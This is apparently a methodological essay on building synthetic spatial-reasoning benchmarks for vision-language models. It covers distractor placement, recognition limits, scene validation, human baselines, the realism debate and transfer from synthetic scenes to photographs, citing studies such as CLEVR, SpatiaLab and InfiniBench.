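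Suppose a designer wants to test the relation "behind" with the question "Is the red cube behind the grey cylinder?" Each question comes with two pictures, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Both contain the same six objects:

| Order, from front to back | "Yes" picture | "No" picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue cube | blue cylinder |
| 2 | red sphere | grey sphere |
| 3 | grey cylinder | red cube |
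| 4 | red cube | grey cylinder |
| 5 | blue cylinder | blue cube |
| 6 | grey sphere | red sphere |

The word "behind" doesn't need its own distractor. A system that ignores it has no basis for answering the two pictures differently, and if it gives the same answer to both, one of those answers is wrong. The other four words need one distractor each. A system that ignores "red", for example, has to choose between the two cubes. The blue cube always leads to the wrong answer, so the system is right half the time, no better than chance. In the same way, the red sphere makes "cube" necessary, the blue cylinder "grey", and the grey sphere "cylinder". These four distractors bring the minimum to six objects.

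The table gives the order of the objects but not their exact depths. The red cube should stand at the same depth in both pictures, with the grey cylinder just in front of it in one and just behind it in the other, so that the cube's depth alone doesn't reveal the answer. The blue cube's position still does, because it is at the front of every "yes" picture and near the back of every "no" picture. A model can't learn this pattern without training on these pictures. Designers who want to use them for training should add pictures with the distractors on the other side, even though those pictures won't test whether the model uses every word.

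### The most objects a model can recognise

To find the maximum, the designer adds objects to these scenes and checks recognition at each size. The check should cover all six original objects, not just the cube and the cylinder, because a model that mistakes the red sphere for a cube will detect two red cubes. To get all six right in 95% of scenes, a model has to get each one right about 99.1% of the time, if its errors are independent.

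Suppose a model lists all six correctly in 99% of scenes with six objects, 97% of scenes with ten and 91% of scenes with fourteen. A designer who accepts recognition errors in up to 5% of scenes would set the maximum at ten objects. Testing 400 scenes of each size would measure a rate near 95% to within about two percentage points.

The check also limits how many of the model's wrong answers recognition errors can explain. If the model answers 80% of the questions about the ten-object scenes correctly, recognition errors account for at most about 3 of the 20 percentage points lost, assuming it recognizes objects as well when answering questions as when listing them.

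Geetha and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B two kinds of question about the same scenes. The model answered correctly 99.5% of the time when asked whether a picture contained a shape of a particular colour, such as a green square, but only 61.8% of the time when asked where one shape was relative to another. Failure to recognise the shapes is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its errors about position.

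However, some of those errors may come from ambiguous questions. Each pair of shapes has a single correct relation (left, right, above or below), based on the positions of their centres. If one shape is almost as far above another as it is to the left, both "above" and "left" are reasonable answers. The placement rules keep shapes apart and away from the borders, but those rules alone don't exclude diagonal pairs.

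Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position*, also recommend testing basic concepts such as recognition before harder ones such as position. Three small models recognised and counted objects well but had trouble with positions. One of them, TinyGPT-V, tended to answer "yes" whatever the question, which is another reason for recognition checks to ask models to name colours and shapes rather than answer yes-or-no questions.

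No single maximum object count suits every model, since some current models can count 150 dots and others become unreliable after three. A designer comparing several models can use the lowest of their maximums, or test each model up to its own maximum and compare results only at the object counts on which all of them were tested.

### Varying one thing at a time

Four kinds of scene are enough to separate the effects of inert distractors, competing distractors and relevant objects:

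| Kind of scene | Relevant objects | Competing distractors | Inert distractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| More inert objects | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| More competing objects | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| More relevant objects | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The inert distractors could be green spheres, which share neither colour nor shape with either description. Comparing the basic scenes with those that have four green spheres shows the effect of added clutter. The three larger kinds of scene all have ten objects, so differences between them can't come from the total number of objects.

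The scenes with more relevant objects contain five grey cylinders, and the question becomes "Is the red cube behind every grey cylinder?" The designer should use this wording for all four kinds of scene, even though "every" sounds odd when there is only one cylinder. Otherwise, the harder wording could itself lower scores on the scenes with more relevant objects. Reporting "yes" and "no" answers separately also helps, because one cylinder behind the cube is enough to justify "no", while "yes" requires checking all five.

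QLEVR's panels offer another way to control which objects are relevant. If a question is about the objects on the triangular panel, the objects on the other panels are irrelevant, although a system still has to find the right panel. The systems that were given the images did better on questions about all the panels together than on questions about particular panels. Li and Søgaard attribute this to the extra visual reasoning needed to pick out a panel.

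### Rendering and checking the scenes

The simplest way to keep everything else the same is to build each ten-object scene from a six-object one, leaving the original objects in place and adding the new ones in empty spaces. The generator should leave enough space around the red cube and the grey cylinder that neither gets closer neighbours. All objects should have the same physical size, and the camera and lights should stay fixed. CLEVR's generator randomly shifts the camera and lights slightly for each picture, which gives the dataset variety but would add noise to a comparison between paired scenes.

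Camera height can affect scores more than the number of distractors does. When Wang and colleagues raised InfiniBench's camera from 1 metre to 2.5 metres, GPT-5's counting score rose from 55.5% to 69.1%. Going from the fewest distractors to the most lowered the score by only about three points. A designer who raises the camera to fit more furniture into view, intending to make the test harder, could therefore make it easier.

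The generator should then run these checks on every scene:

1. The scene has exactly one red cube, and one grey cylinder unless the question asks about several. Running the question on the scene graph gives the intended answer.
2. For each of the words "red", "cube", "grey" and "cylinder", the scene contains a distractor that leads to the wrong answer if a system ignores that word.
3. Every pair that a system might compare, with or without one of these words, is separated by a clear margin in depth.
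4. Enough of each object is visible.
5. The scene contains as many objects as the designer asked for.

If either picture in a pair fails, the generator should discard both.

For the visibility check, requiring a minimum percentage of each object to be visible works better than CLEVR's fixed number of pixels, which allows a large object to be mostly hidden. InfiniBench calculates the share of an object that other things block from view and rejects camera positions where that share is too high. A designer could require, for example, that at least 80% of each object is visible.

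Checking the number of objects is useful because generators can fail to place everything. When Wang and colleagues requested rooms with many objects, the earlier generator Infinigen scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the request, compared with 0.98 for InfiniBench. Some generators that use a language model to plan the room came closer to the requested number than Infinigen but let objects overlap. One averaged 13.5 colliding pairs in its fullest rooms.

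*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) uses similar checks when generating puzzles to tell people from computer programs. Its generator rejects scenes with overlapping objects, narrow margins, poor visibility or more than one right answer. It also calculates each answer from the scene data, so changes in lighting or texture can't affect the answer.

### Reporting the results

For each of the four kinds of scene, the designer should report recognition accuracy, accuracy on single questions, and the share of pairs with both answers right. A single average would hide how the kinds compare. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on single questions and 25% on pairs. With 400 pairs for each kind of scene, the margin of error on the paired score is at most about five percentage points.

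People should answer the same questions about the same scenes as the model. If their accuracy also falls in the ten-object scenes, the pictures may be unclear, and a model's lower score is weaker evidence of a problem with the model. The human results should be broken down by question type too. On CLEVR, people scored 96.6% on existence questions but 86.7% on counting questions, and comparing a model with their overall average of 92.6% would hide this difference.

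CLEVR's human scores are based on majority votes among three people on 5,500 questions. Voting can make people look more accurate than they are individually. If each person is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. A model that answers each question once should therefore be compared with the accuracy of individual people.

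People often take longer to search a crowded picture without making more mistakes, so their response times can reveal difficulty that their accuracy doesn't. Kharlamova and colleagues used people's response times to decide how much each setting, such as the number of objects, should count towards a puzzle's difficulty. But a difficulty scale based on people won't always fit models. In Wick's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble spotting a tilted bar.

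### When the minimum exceeds the maximum

A weak model may make too many recognition errors even in scenes with the minimum number of objects. If it can reliably recognise only five objects, the six-object question about the red cube is unsuitable for it.

The simplest solution is to ask an easier question. "Is the cube behind the cylinder?" needs only four objects: the cube, the cylinder, and a sphere at each end of the scene. A model that ignores "cube" or "cylinder" may use one of the spheres instead and get the wrong answer. This question still tests the relation, but not whether the model can combine a colour with a shape. A designer who needs the colours can test one or two words in each scene, but will learn less from each answer.

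Making the objects easier to tell apart can raise the maximum. Geetha and colleagues' pictures include both squares and rectangles, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 80.6% on questions about shape alone and 96.8% on questions about colour. One possible reason is that a square is a kind of rectangle, so "Does this image have a rectangle?" has no clear answer if the picture contains only a square. Replacing the rectangles with stars would remove this ambiguity. Larger objects and more distinct colours would also help.

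The designer can also give the model a correct list of the objects and their positions. This removes the limit on recognition, but a good score no longer shows that the model can see the relation in a picture.

### The dispute over realism

Researchers disagree about how useful tests with so few objects are. In *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, Kuhnle (2020) defends simple scenes by distinguishing two reasons for testing a system. One is to find out how well it will perform in a particular application, which requires realistic data. The other is to find out whether it has a particular ability, such as counting. He argues that realistic pictures can make an ability harder to test because they add other difficulties.

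Kuhnle compares his approach to unit testing in software, where programmers test each small part of a program separately. His generator, ShapeWorld, produces simple scenes for testing one ability at a time. Earlier work had found that several systems performed about equally well overall, but his separate tests showed large differences in how they handled particular kinds of statement. He presents these tests as a supplement to realistic benchmarks. Johnson and colleagues likewise recommended using CLEVR with other datasets.

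*SpatiaLab* argues that synthetic scenes oversimplify spatial structure and make models look better than they are. Its 1,400 questions are about real photographs of cluttered places, which contain 21.5 objects on average, 11.9 of them only partly visible. The best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 87.6% for people. On questions about relative position, it scored 66.0% and people scored 91.5%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

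GPT-5 scored 99.5% on What'sUp's photographs of two objects, while the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 62.7% on SpatiaLab's questions about relative position. These scores support the claim that good results on simple scenes don't guarantee good results in clutter. The two models are different, but the gap is large enough that it's risky to treat a nearly perfect score on two objects as evidence that spatial reasoning is solved.

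SpatiaLab can't show how much of the difficulty comes from clutter, because the number of objects doesn't vary independently of the questions' other demands. The questions chain together an average of two spatial references, more than half require identifying a specific colour, pattern or other detail, and about one in six requires mental rotation. *SpatiaLab* plausibly attributes many errors to models confusing objects in crowded scenes, but testing this would require removing the other objects and asking the same question again.

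Realistic scenes also make it harder to be sure of the right answer. People scored 74.1% on SpatiaLab's multiple-choice questions about depth and hidden objects, and 50.2% when they had to answer in their own words. An AI model graded the written answers and agreed with the majority of human graders 88% of the time. Some of the recorded errors may therefore come from unclear questions or faulty grading.

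Simple scenes are better for testing whether a model can use a relation, while cluttered scenes are better for testing whether it can do so in a real kitchen or street. The most useful evidence would come from asking the same question in a simple scene and again as clutter is gradually added. InfiniBench comes close to this because designers can control the number of irrelevant objects in its realistic rooms.

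### Transfer from synthetic scenes to photographs

If simple scenes had nothing in common with real ones, training on them shouldn't help with photographs. Rizzoli and colleagues tested this with about 1,300 synthetic pictures, each showing one shape on a black background. They then tested the models on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They also trained models on synthetic pictures with one, three or five distractors, and on an equally small set of photographs balanced by position and type of object. The table shows average accuracy on the photographs over five training runs, in percentages:

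| Model | Before training | No distractors | One | Three | Five | Trained on balanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 42 | 42 | 54 | 48 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 65 | 66 | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| Molmo | 39 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 54 | 61 |
| CLIP | 22 | 22 | 14 | 22 | 28 | 36 |

Training on single shapes improved four of the five models by 12 to 20 percentage points. For LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, it worked about as well as training on photographs. Most of the improvement came from the first 130 pictures. These results are good evidence that what models learn from very simple scenes can carry over to real ones.

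Rizzoli and colleagues also report that the synthetic pictures worked better than COCO's full training set of 161,000 questions. That comparison is less informative than the one with the small balanced set of photographs, because they kept the same training settings for a set more than 100 times larger, and the training evidently went wrong. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, gave an empty answer to every question afterwards.

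The effect of distractors is less clear than Rizzoli and colleagues suggest, and their results don't identify a best number. They conclude that a moderate number helps and that too many can hurt, but three distractors improved only LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, and Molmo did best with five. LLaVA-NeXT's 12-point gain could be due to chance, because its scores without distractors had a standard deviation of 16 points between runs. Averaged over all five models, accuracy was 49% with no distractors, 48% with one, and 51% with either three or five.

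The kind of distractor may have limited the benefit. When the target was a white shape, all the distractors were white, so only its shape mattered, and when it was a coloured plus sign, all the distractors were plus signs, so only its colour mattered. The models never had to use both words in a phrase such as "red plus". Rizzoli and colleagues didn't test this with the photographs either, because they asked only about objects with no others of their kind in the picture.

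The task also involves no relation between objects, since a model can answer "Where is the person?" by finding the person and judging which part of the picture they are in. The study therefore shows that learning to locate an object can transfer to photographs, but not whether learning a relation such as "behind" would too. Rizzoli and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Training on realistic pictures doesn't guarantee a general improvement either. *SpatiaLab* reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40% of the benchmark raised its score by 11 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but by only one point on questions it had to answer in its own words. Much of what the model learnt may have been how to choose among the options.

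Training models on the kind of scene a benchmark uses can also make its scores less useful for predicting performance elsewhere. Before training, the five models scored between 12% and 67% on Rizzoli and colleagues' single-shape pictures. These scores had a correlation above 0.95 with the models' scores on photographs, though five models are too few to be sure of the pattern. After training on single shapes, all five scored at least 96% on the synthetic pictures, while their scores on photographs ranged from 22% to 65%.
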